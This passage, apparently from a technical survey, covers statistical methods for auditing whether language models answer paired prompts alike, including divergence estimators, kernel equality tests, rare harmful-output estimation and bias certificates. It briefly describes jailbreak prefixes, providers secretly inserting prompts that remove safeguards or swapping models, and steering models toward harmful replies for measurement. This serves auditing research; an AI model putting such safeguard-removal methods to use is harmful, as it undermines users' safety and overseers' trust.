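Price and colleagues remove a factor of about 1/ε² with *multilevel Monte Carlo*, a technique that combines many rough estimates with a few precise ones:

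1. Score many texts with few repeated queries and average the results. This is cheap but biased.
2. Take about half as many new texts. Score each one with the original number of repeats and again with twice as many, and average the difference between the two results.
3. Keep doubling the repeats and halving the number of texts.
4. Add all the average differences to the first average.

The intermediate terms cancel in expectation, so the total has only the small bias of the most precise level. Both scores in a difference use the same text, which keeps the differences small. At each level, the variance of the differences roughly halves while the compute per text doubles, so every level needs about the same total compute. With ε = 0.05, the scheme replaces a factor of 400 with a logarithmic factor of about 9, ignoring constants.

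For this scheme, Price and colleagues average |w(X)| over texts drawn equally from P and Q, instead of averaging R over texts from P. This average also equals the total variation distance, but it is less sensitive to errors when a score comes out near zero. They handle sampled tokens the same way, treating each draw as a very noisy probability estimate that gives 1 to the sampled token and 0 to all others. The σ² of this estimate is at most K − 1, which gives the n²K/ε² bound.

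### The distance between two serving programs

The distance of 0.586 between vLLM and SGLang came from 512 replies generated by each program. For 1,024 texts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sampling error below about 0.04 at 95% confidence. Changes in the set-up had much larger effects:

| Prompt | Tokens kept at each step | Estimated distance at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| story about a robot | 5 | 0.86 |
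| story about a robot | 20 | 0.59 |
| story about a robot | 100 | 0.45 |
| coding task | 20 | 0.37 |

Keeping more tokens reduced the distance because fewer texts contained a token that one program had excluded. Such texts accounted for 0.73 of the distance at k = 5 and 0.06 at k = 100.

The programs' disagreement seems to vary with the prompt because the model is more confident on some prompts than on others. The tokens it chose had an average probability of 0.70 in the code and 0.54 in the story, and the two programs disagreed less about tokens with probabilities near 1. Price and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they checked only two prompts. An auditor comparing prompt pairs should therefore measure the numerical noise separately for each prompt, for example by estimating the distance between a prompt and itself.

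Rescoring the same texts in batches of 256 and 1,024 gave 0.363 and 0.423, respectively, down from the original 0.586. Price and colleagues attribute the drop to the batches, but the rescored values used the top 100 tokens and the original used the top 20, so part of the drop may come from the looser cutoff.

The scoring method can also introduce errors. SGLang's built-in function for scoring a whole text gave probability zero to 37% of the texts that SGLang had generated. Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the given text again, forcing every token and recording its probability. With this method, no text had probability zero under the program that had generated it. For a prompt pair, scoring one prompt's reply after the other prompt in a single pass carries the same risk as the built-in function, while forced generation is safer but slower.

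The multilevel scheme saved fewer queries than one might expect from its formula. On 2,000-token texts, it needed up to 4.4 times fewer queries than a fixed number of repeats chosen from the same pilot data, but only 1.3 times fewer than the best fixed number in hindsight. When the probabilities were almost free of noise, it had no advantage.

On an artificial pair of distributions with a known distance of 0.388, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact logits. The distance was even harder to estimate on real texts. The least likely token in a typical 500-token reply had a probability of about 0.0008, so estimating every token's probability would take more than 1,000 draws at each position. Even with 250,000 draws per text, a simple estimator recovered only 0.16 of the distance of 0.586.

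### Estimating KL divergence

The direct way to estimate the KL divergence between two text distributions P and Q is to average ln(P(X)/Q(X)) over texts X drawn from P. This estimate is unbiased, but the log-ratio can vary widely between texts, and a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) instead uses the chain rule to add up the next-token KL divergences along each text. This replaces the log-ratio of each sampled token with its average over all the tokens the model could have drawn, a technique called *Rao-Blackwellisation*. It adds little computation because both models already calculate every next-token probability. The estimate also can't be negative.

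Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The average KL divergence over 512 prompts was 6.76 nats. With one text per prompt, the estimator reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the number of texts needed for a given precision. Another common estimator adds Q(X)/P(X) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term has an expected value of zero and keeps each result from being negative. But a few texts had very large ratios, and the estimate was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

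Amini and colleagues' Rao-Blackwellised estimator can have a higher variance than the direct one, although they state that it never does. Suppose the first prompt always gets the complete reply "Yes" or "No", each with probability ½. The second gets "Yes" with probability ¼ and a reply that starts with "No" with probability ¾, but only a third of those replies end after that word. Each one-word reply then has probability ½ under the first prompt and ¼ under the second. The direct estimator gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for either reply, which is exactly right. The Rao-Blackwellised one gives 0.14 for "Yes" and 1.24 for "No", which is right only on average. Log-ratios at different positions can offset each other, and averaging each token separately loses this effect.

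These estimators fail when the KL divergence is infinite. Amini and colleagues assume that it is finite, but it is infinite for vLLM and SGLang because one program excluded tokens that the other allowed. An auditor can make it finite by using the probabilities from before top-k sampling, but these don't describe the replies that users receive. Adding a small constant to every probability also makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the constant.

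Even when the log-ratio is finite, it has no fixed upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give a sample size as it does for R. KL divergence is still useful for long replies whose total variation distance is close to 1, because it can keep growing as the change gets larger.

### Kernel tests on complete replies

An auditor who can only collect complete replies can measure how similar they are instead of waiting for exact repeats. A *kernel* k(x, y) is a function that scores the similarity of two texts. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the similarity of replies within each group with the similarity between groups:

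MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent replies to the first prompt, and y and y′ are independent replies to the second. If the two distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

The auditor uses a *permutation test* to judge whether the observed MMD² is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups, recomputes MMD², and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects equality of the two distributions at the 5% level.

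Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this method to check whether companies that offer access to a model are running the version they claim. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. They compare only replies to the same question and average the squared distances over questions, so opposite changes on different questions can't cancel. An auditor testing prompt pairs can group the replies by question in the same way.

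With 25 prompts, an average of 10 replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change in about three runs out of four. The changes included hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A kernel that counts only identical texts did worse, since a small sample may contain no duplicates. The test also detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

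This kernel can miss even a complete change in meaning because it compares the tokens at each position separately. Suppose the first prompt gets "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" half the time, while the second gets "Yes, unsafe" half the time and "No, safe" half the time. If each word is one token, both prompts have the same distribution of words at each position, so MMD² is zero. It is zero even though the two prompts never get the same reply and the total variation distance is 1.

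Small changes in precision are also hard to detect. Gao and colleagues' test had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), neither MMD nor two other tests reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model.

Changes that affect only some replies are even harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considered a provider that randomly sends some requests to a different model. With 20% of requests redirected, the MMD test did no better than chance, because redirecting a share s of requests multiplies the total variation distance by s but MMD² by s². At 20%, only 4% of the original MMD² remains. The same reduction would occur if a user's opinion changed the model's behaviour on one reply in five.

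MMD can't be simply converted to a tolerance on total variation. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))² over all texts. If two prompts each have a million equally likely replies and share none of them, MMD² is only 0.000002, although the total variation distance is 1.

Other tests reduce each text to a single number. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* computes that number from the ranks of the reply's tokens in a trusted model's predictions. The test checks whether the numbers for the suspect service's replies are spread evenly among those for the trusted model's own replies. It had higher power than MMD in all six experiments in which a provider secretly added a prompt designed to remove the model's safeguards. These experiments resemble prompt pairs, since only the model's instructions change.

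*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of text features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. As with an answer map, a gap reliably above the tolerance proves a violation, but a small gap doesn't show that the text distributions are close.

### Tests on an agent's choice of tool

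A model that acts as an agent can call tools, for example to send an email or create a calendar entry. Some services return these calls but no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which tool a model chooses when several can do the same job. Each task offers a few equivalent tools in random order, with descriptions of similar length. The answer map assigns each reply the name of the chosen tool, with extra categories for a missing or malformed call. The kernel scores 1 if two replies choose the same tool for the same task and 0 otherwise, so the test statistic is a sum of squared differences between shares.

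With 20 tasks and 50 choices per task, the test told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models. It raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. Smaller budgets also worked well if each task had enough samples:

| Tasks | Choices per task | Total queries | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 68.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 95.2% |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 97.5% |

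One of their experiments is very close to a prompt-pair test. They kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The new prompt was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They compared each model's outputs with each new prompt to its outputs without a system prompt, which gave 15 cases. The text-based MMD test rejected equality in 10 of them, the rank-based test in 8 and the tool test in 1.

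Wang, Zhao and colleagues count all these rejections as false alarms because they want to identify the model, and the model hadn't changed. But if the aim is to audit prompt invariance, the text tests may have detected a real effect of the prompt. Even the single space led the text-based MMD test to reject equality for three of the five models. The results suggest that small changes to a prompt often alter a model's wording without much effect on its choice of tool.

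Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared reported token counts with expected counts for 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44% didn't match the model's official prompt format. Some of these services had inserted a hidden system prompt. If a service inserts the same text into both prompts of a pair, the comparison is still valid, but its result may not apply to the same model elsewhere.

The tool test can also miss partial changes. It detected a provider passing off GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o when 40% of requests still went to the real GPT-4o, but not when 50% did.

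The test can also miss small shifts across many tasks. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two tools on each of 20 tasks, and a new prompt changes every split to 55/45. If an audit samples 50 choices per task under each prompt, the test would detect the change only about 20% of the time. If every split changed to 60/40, the test would still miss the change in more than one audit in five.

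## Bounds that feasible sampling cannot establish

An audit of ordinary size will probably miss a violation that occurs in one reply in a million, or on one prompt pair in a million. Feasible sampling therefore cannot establish a bound on the probability ratio for every answer, a very low limit on the probability of a dangerous answer, or a tolerance that holds for every possible prompt pair. An auditor who wants such a guarantee has to get more access to the model, accept a weaker guarantee, or limit the claim to prompts from a stated source.

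### Ratio bounds

Gilbert and McMillan asked how many outputs an outsider needs to verify that an algorithm is differentially private. Their two databases, which differ in one record, correspond to the two prompts in a pair, and the published outputs correspond to the answers. The test must pass an algorithm that meets the privacy bound and fail one that exceeds it by more than a margin α, each with probability at least 2/3.

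Without slack, no finite number of replies is enough to establish a bound on the ratio between an answer's probabilities under two prompts. Suppose the specification allows a ratio of at most 1.1. One model gives a dangerous answer with probability one in a million under both prompts, so it meets the bound. Another gives it with probability one in a million under the first prompt and one in a trillion under the second, so its ratio is a million. The two models differ only in their replies to the second prompt, where the total variation distance between them is about 10⁻⁶ per reply. For a test to be right two times in three on both models, the distributions of the data sets they produce must be at least 1/3 apart. Each independent reply adds at most about 10⁻⁶ to that distance, so the test needs at least 333,000 replies. For any larger budget, the same example works with an even rarer answer.

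Adding slack δ makes the bound testable, but the number of replies needed grows as 1/α², where α is the margin. A small change in the probability of a common answer is the hardest to detect. If the margin is as small as the slack usually recommended for privacy, about 10⁻⁸, the test needs on the order of 10¹⁶ replies. A margin of 0.01 is feasible. With a factor of 1.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 51,000 replies per prompt to estimate one event's excess over the ratio bound to within 0.01 at 99% confidence, roughly the same as for total variation. But a slack of 0.01 would allow a dangerous answer to go from never occurring to occurring in one reply in 100. The slack that sampling can verify is therefore too large for the rare answers that make a ratio bound attractive.

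Gilbert and McMillan also consider an algorithm owner who supplies a full description of the output distributions. For a language model, this would be the claimed probability of each answer to each prompt. The auditor first calculates whether the claimed distributions satisfy the bound, then samples replies to check whether the model matches them. The table gives the number of replies needed per prompt, omitting constant factors, where k is the number of possible answers and β is the smallest probability of any answer under either prompt.

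| Claim | Samples only | Samples and a claimed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound without slack | impossible | at least 1/(βα²), at most ln k/(α²β²) |
| Ratio bound with slack | at least about k or 1/α², whichever is larger; at most k/α² | at most √k/α² |

For three answers, a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 0.05 for the rarest answer, the limits without slack are 2,000 and 44,000 replies. If the rarest answer's probability is one in a million, the limits are 100 million and 110 trillion. The description also has to be detailed. Gilbert and McMillan prove that knowing only the average output under each input isn't enough to verify the bound without slack.

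### Why a verifiable guarantee is a breakable one

Gilbert and McMillan's most general result applies with or without a description. Suppose a test needs r replies per prompt, and take any model that exceeds the bound by more than the margin. Someone given r replies to one of the two prompts can try to work out which prompt it was by drawing r replies to the neutral prompt and running the test on the two batches. The test will probably pass if the unknown batch also came from the neutral prompt, because the distributions are then identical, and will probably fail if it came from the other prompt. Therefore r replies are enough to identify the prompt.

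This is a problem for privacy, because the guarantee is meant to prevent anyone from telling the two databases apart, even after seeing many outputs. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that a guarantee that can be verified efficiently can also be broken efficiently. However, the proof covers only algorithms that fail the guarantee. An algorithm that ignores its database, for example, satisfies every such guarantee and reveals nothing about the data.

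With prompt pairs, the user's opinion is usually not a secret, so it does no harm if an observer can infer it from the replies. But the same argument in reverse gives the minimum number of replies an audit needs. If some model violates the bound, yet an observer would need a million replies to tell which prompt it received, then every valid test of that bound needs at least a million replies per prompt.

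Sampling can still *refute* a ratio bound. If a dangerous answer appears ten times in 10,000 replies to the first prompt and never in 10,000 replies to the second, its probability is at least 0.00054 under the first and at most 0.0003 under the second, each at 95% confidence. The ratio is then at least 1.8 with 90% confidence, which violates a limit of 1.1. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (Kutta, Askin and Dunsche, 2022) applies this approach to a related measure, an average of the ratios that gives large ones extra weight. The method estimates a lower limit on the privacy loss for one pair of databases, which is also a lower limit for the worst pair. Small probabilities in the denominator make the estimate unstable, so the method raises any below a chosen floor to that floor. It can also take the largest limit over N pairs, but with 95% confidence for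 each pair, the guaranteed confidence is only 0.95ᴺ, or 36% for 20 pairs.

### Rare answers

A ceiling on the probability of a dangerous answer is easier to test than a ratio. Suppose an auditor draws N independent replies and never sees the answer. If its probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

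By the *rule of three*, if none of *n* independent replies contains a dangerous recommendation, we can be 95% confident that the probability of one is at most about 3/*n*. A thousand clean replies therefore give a bound of about 0.3%, and establishing a bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean replies. A model whose true probability is one in ten million would still fail that test 26% of the time, by producing at least one dangerous recommendation in the 3 million replies.

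Now suppose the answer has a probability of one in a million under the first prompt and never occurs under the second. With 10,000 replies to each prompt, the auditor has a 99% chance of never seeing it. The auditor would need to see it several times to show that the two rates differ. If the rates were equal, the chance that five occurrences all came from the first prompt would be 1/32, or about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five, the auditor needs about 9.2 million replies to each prompt. At 500 tokens per reply, that is about 9 billion tokens for a single pair of prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the dangerous answer, that answer would occur over 2,500 times a day.

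### Estimating what a sample would miss

Several recent methods estimate such probabilities with far fewer replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing how much a small sample misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

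To avoid drawing so many replies, they use *importance sampling*. They construct an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies likelier. They then draw replies x from this unsafe model U and correct for the change:

P(harmful) = E_U[ P(x)/U(x) if x is harmful, else 0 ]

Suppose U gives a dangerous reply 10% of the time, and each such reply is 100,000 times more likely under U than under the original model. A thousand replies sampled from U then include about 100 dangerous ones, each with a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated probability of a dangerous reply from the original model is one in a million. On the paper's benchmarks, the method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

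This requires the original model's token probabilities, and U must be able to produce every reply the original can and produce the relevant ones often enough. If U rarely gives a kind of harmful reply that the original model gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error will not be detectable from the sample. Angell and colleagues can mix some of the original model into U at each token, which rules out infinite weights. But with an even mix, the weight of a 100-token reply can still be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, so Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful upper limit. They also checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000.

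Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe model. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, and use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in the rare answer. Suppose two of 100 unfinished replies look risky and each reply has a weight of 0.01. The algorithm might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and reduce the other 98 to 50 with a total weight of 0.98. It then continues all 100. The final estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in the rare answer. This estimate is correct on average however poor the grouping is, but a poor grouping can make it vary widely, and it can even be zero in almost every run.

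The remaining errors are large compared with any ratio an auditor would want to certify. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains the altered model instead of steering it. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the method needed only 128 replies per estimate after training. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If the estimate is 16 times too high for one prompt and 16 times too low for the other, two equal probabilities appear to differ by a factor of about 250.

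Other work studies rare *prompts*. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, assuming the model always outputs its top token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for this problem on models with one to four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for inputs that produce the token often found none and returned zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more, and it depends on a fitted distribution of activations that can be wrong in the tails. For the rarest tokens, even the reference values rest on only about four occurrences in about 4.3 billion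 random inputs.

For prompt pairs, these methods are better suited to finding violations than to certifying their absence. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A rough estimate can detect a change that large, but it can't show that a ratio is below 1.4.

### From tested pairs to all pairs

Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompt pairs at random from a log and all of them pass. This doesn't limit the distance for the worst pair, because the model could reverse its answer on any pair outside the sample. It does limit the fraction γ of pairs in that log that violate the tolerance. The *Clopper-Pearson* upper limit is the value of γ at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur with probability 5%. For f failures among n pairs, it solves

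Σᵢ₌₀ᶠ C(n, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from n. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − γ)ⁿ = 0.05, the rule of three again.

| Failures among 300 pairs | 95% upper limit on the failing fraction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million pairs without a failure.

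The calculation assumes correct verdicts, but verdicts based on sampled replies can be wrong. If a violating pair passes by mistake with probability at most η, at least a fraction γ(1 − η) of random pairs will fail the test. The auditor therefore has to divide the upper limit by 1 − η. This hardly matters for η = 1%, but a test that misses half of all violations doubles the limit from 1% to 2%. False alarms make the limit looser but don't invalidate it. If non-violating pairs fail 1% of the time, an invariant model will fail about three of the 300 pairs, and the limit rises to 2.6%. Each pair also needs a full test. Distinguishing distances of 0.025 and 0.05 takes 34,000 replies per prompt for yes-or-no answers, or about 20 million replies for 300 pairs.

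Gilbert and McMillan use the same two-stage design for random differential privacy. Their test draws pairs of databases, tests each pair several times, takes the majority verdict and counts the pairs that fail. It needs roughly r ln(1/γ)/γ samples, where r is the number needed to test one pair. They conclude that without a description of the algorithm being tested, efficient verification must permit violations on both unlikely inputs and unlikely outputs. Neither permitted probability can be extremely small. Their method also assumes that the verifier knows at least the approximate distribution of inputs.

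In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from the tested prompts to the worst one. They estimate the probability that each test query leads to a harmful behaviour, fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of such worst-query forecasts, 34% were too low. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that the tail keeps its shape. Using it to forecast the largest distance between prompt pairs would require checking that distances follow the same pattern.

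### Certificates for counterfactual bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied Clopper-Pearson intervals to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Their framework, LLMCert-B, starts with a fixed set of prompts, for example one that asks the model to continue a sentence about a woman in some profession and another that asks the same about a man. It then repeats these steps 50 times:

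1. Draw a random prefix and put it before every prompt in the set.
2. Get one reply to each prompt.
3. Use an automatic detector to decide whether the replies, taken together, show bias.

The result is a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased set of replies. The prefixes are either random tokens, a mix of instructions from known *jailbreaks* (texts designed to get around a model's safety training) with some tokens randomly replaced, or a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model with noise added. The last kind requires access to the model.

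Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of the results for 250 sets of prompts about men and women, with the interval limits averaged over the sets.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random prefixes | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
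| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

All five models look almost equally good without a prefix or with a random one, but they differ widely with mixed jailbreaks. The choice of prompt distribution therefore matters more than the statistics. Random prefixes can include any jailbreak of the same length, but with a vocabulary the size of Qwen's, the chance of drawing a particular 20-token jailbreak is below one in 10¹⁰³.

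When the detector finds no bias in 50 draws, the confidence interval for the probability that it judges a response unbiased runs from 0.93 to 1. Even the best possible certificate from 50 draws is therefore consistent with the detector finding bias in up to 7% of responses. The detector's verdicts also matched human judgement in 76% of cases, so the interval doesn't directly bound the rate of bias a person would find. Refusals count as unbiased, and they account for several of the good results.

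An LLMCert-B certificate also does not bound the distance between two answer distributions, because each prompt gets only one reply per draw, and single replies can differ by chance. If a model's replies are hostile 10% of the time for both men and women, a detector that flags any disparity will flag 18% of draws. To certify invariance, an auditor would have to replace the single replies with a distance test for each pair, which takes much more sampling, as calculated above.

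A certificate is less informative when its prompt distribution is unclear, so *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. A program specifies how to assemble random prompts from a graph of related questions or facts, and how to judge the replies. Another auditor can read the program, rerun it with new draws or change the distribution. The paper also combines the language with BEAVER's bounds for individual prompts, and reports with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution.

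If a claim has to hold for every pair of prompts, the auditor can restrict it to a list short enough to test in full, such as 200 fixed questions, each asked with and without a stated opinion. The claim then covers only those exact prompts, not versions with an added greeting or a different opinion.

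## What comparisons of paired prompts have found, and how to set the tolerance

Researchers have compared paired prompts in medicine, hiring-style decisions and tests of sycophancy. Few have measured a distance between answer distributions, and fewer still have specified how large a distance is acceptable. Their most useful finding for setting that limit is that a harmless rewording often changes a model's answers about as much as the feature under study does.

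### Similarities between replies

Rauba and colleagues look for a change in the distribution of replies without an answer map. Their method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, works as follows:

1. Draw k replies to each prompt.
2. Convert every reply to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Compute the similarities between pairs of replies to the original prompt, and between replies to the original and replies to the altered prompt. The effect size ω is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities.
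4. Use a permutation test to judge whether ω is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The test shuffles replies, not similarities, because each reply contributes to many similarities, which are therefore not independent.

In the main case study, nine models answered a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. Rauba and colleagues expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to make no difference, and four others, such as comedian and child, to change the replies. The table shows how many shifts were significant at the 5% level.

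| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models don't follow the expected pattern, although Llama-3.1-8B does. The significance levels apply to each test separately, so 72 tests would produce three or four false alarms even if no role had any effect. The models are also several generations old, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

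When the test finds no significant difference, the replies may still differ in ways the embedding doesn't capture. The effect size, ω, is also hard to interpret. For GPT-4, roles without a significant effect had ω values between 0.15 and 0.27, so a tolerance on ω would have to allow for a large and unknown amount of noise.

The comparison can also miss a change no matter how many samples are drawn. Suppose the original prompt gets yes and no equally often, and replies with the same answer have nearly identical embeddings. Two replies to the original prompt then match half the time. If the altered prompt always gets a yes, a reply to the original prompt also matches a reply to the altered prompt half the time. The two sets of similarities look the same, although the total variation distance between the output distributions is 0.5. If the two prompts were exchanged, the test would easily detect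 the change. The maximum mean discrepancy avoids this problem because it also uses the similarities among replies to the altered prompt.

### Harmless rewording as a baseline

Changing "he" to "she" throughout a medical question changes both the patient's gender and the tokens the model processes, so either could cause a change in the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each such edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens but should not change the answer.

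The study started with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and excluded those for which gender was clinically relevant. It tested two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by swapping gender | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Answers changed by paraphrase | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.27 | 0.038 |

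For the smaller model, there is no clear evidence that gender matters more than wording, though without the second row a reader would probably conclude that gender affects one diagnosis in seven. For the larger model, the effect of gender exceeds that of wording by a statistically significant amount, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

The null hypothesis here differs from that of an equality test. For question i, let dᵢ(gender) be the divergence between the answer distributions for the original and the gender-swapped prompt, and dᵢ(paraphrase) the divergence between those for the original and the paraphrase. The hypothesis is

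E[dᵢ(gender) − dᵢ(paraphrase)] ≤ 0

This means the gender swap moves the answers no further, on average, than the paraphrase does. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the observed average is too large for that to be plausible. For flip rates (the shares of questions whose answer changes), Yang and colleagues instead resample the questions many times and recompute the difference each time.

Failing to reject this hypothesis doesn't prove that gender has no extra effect. The smaller model's excess was 0.8 points, and the p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so an excess of up to about 3 points is compatible with the data.

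Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study based on MedPerturb, a benchmark whose results had suggested that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as tests. Each description had four altered versions, with gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language added or colourful language added. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests.

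After correction for multiple testing, the effect was significantly larger than that of a paraphrase in only five tests, all of colourful language on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the question about managing at home, the share of that model's answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with a paraphrase. Neither gender edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase on any question for either model.

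With 100 descriptions, comparing flip rates can miss sizeable effects. If paraphrasing changed 10% of answers and swapping gender changed 15%, independently of each other, the corrected test would detect the difference only about 6% of the time. But the procedure can detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did.

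Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the smaller model's answers about managing at home, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. When Yang and colleagues used a short irrelevant sentence as the baseline instead, both style edits had significant effects, and colourful language did so even for the larger model. That baseline was too mild, because the style edits typically changed more than half of the tokens. Matched paraphrases were also hard to produce for such heavy edits. Only 43 of 196 came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too few tokens. This shortfall strengthens the negative results, because even a milder baseline accounted for the effects, but it slightly weakens the positive result for colourful language.

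A similar analysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a loan, found no significant excess for any of 14 demographic comparisons. Some raw effects were as large as one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. The original study tested a different model, so this analysis doesn't refute its result.

### What flip rates miss

Yang and colleagues found a clear gender effect in short professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the person in each biography was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender and asked again. Changing a man to a woman reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

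The effect barely shows up in the flip rate because the models were nearly certain about most biographies. Reducing the log-odds by 0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38 at even odds, but by only about two in ten million at log-odds of 15. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to even odds for the answer to flip.

Divergences between the probabilities do detect such changes. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but both divergences were. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with known effects, Jensen-Shannon and KL divergence usually detected moderate effects, while flip rates rarely did better than chance. When 99 of 100 answers were the same, two measures based on counts of paired answers never detected an effect.

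The biography study used regression to measure the direction of the gender effect. It coded a change to female as +1 and a change to male as −1, then estimated how much the log-odds moved with this code. Effects that vary in direction average out in this estimate, but a consistent bias against women does not.

A highly statistically significant effect can still be small. At temperature 1, reducing the log-odds by 0.5 lowers the probability by less than 0.05 unless the original log-odds are within about 2 of zero. Most of these pairs would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.05 if the shift were the same for every biography. An auditor who wants to rule out even a small systematic bias needs a separate limit on the average signed change.

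### What sycophancy studies compare

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add opposite opinions to the same question, for example "I'm certain it's A" and "I'm certain it's not A". Their score is

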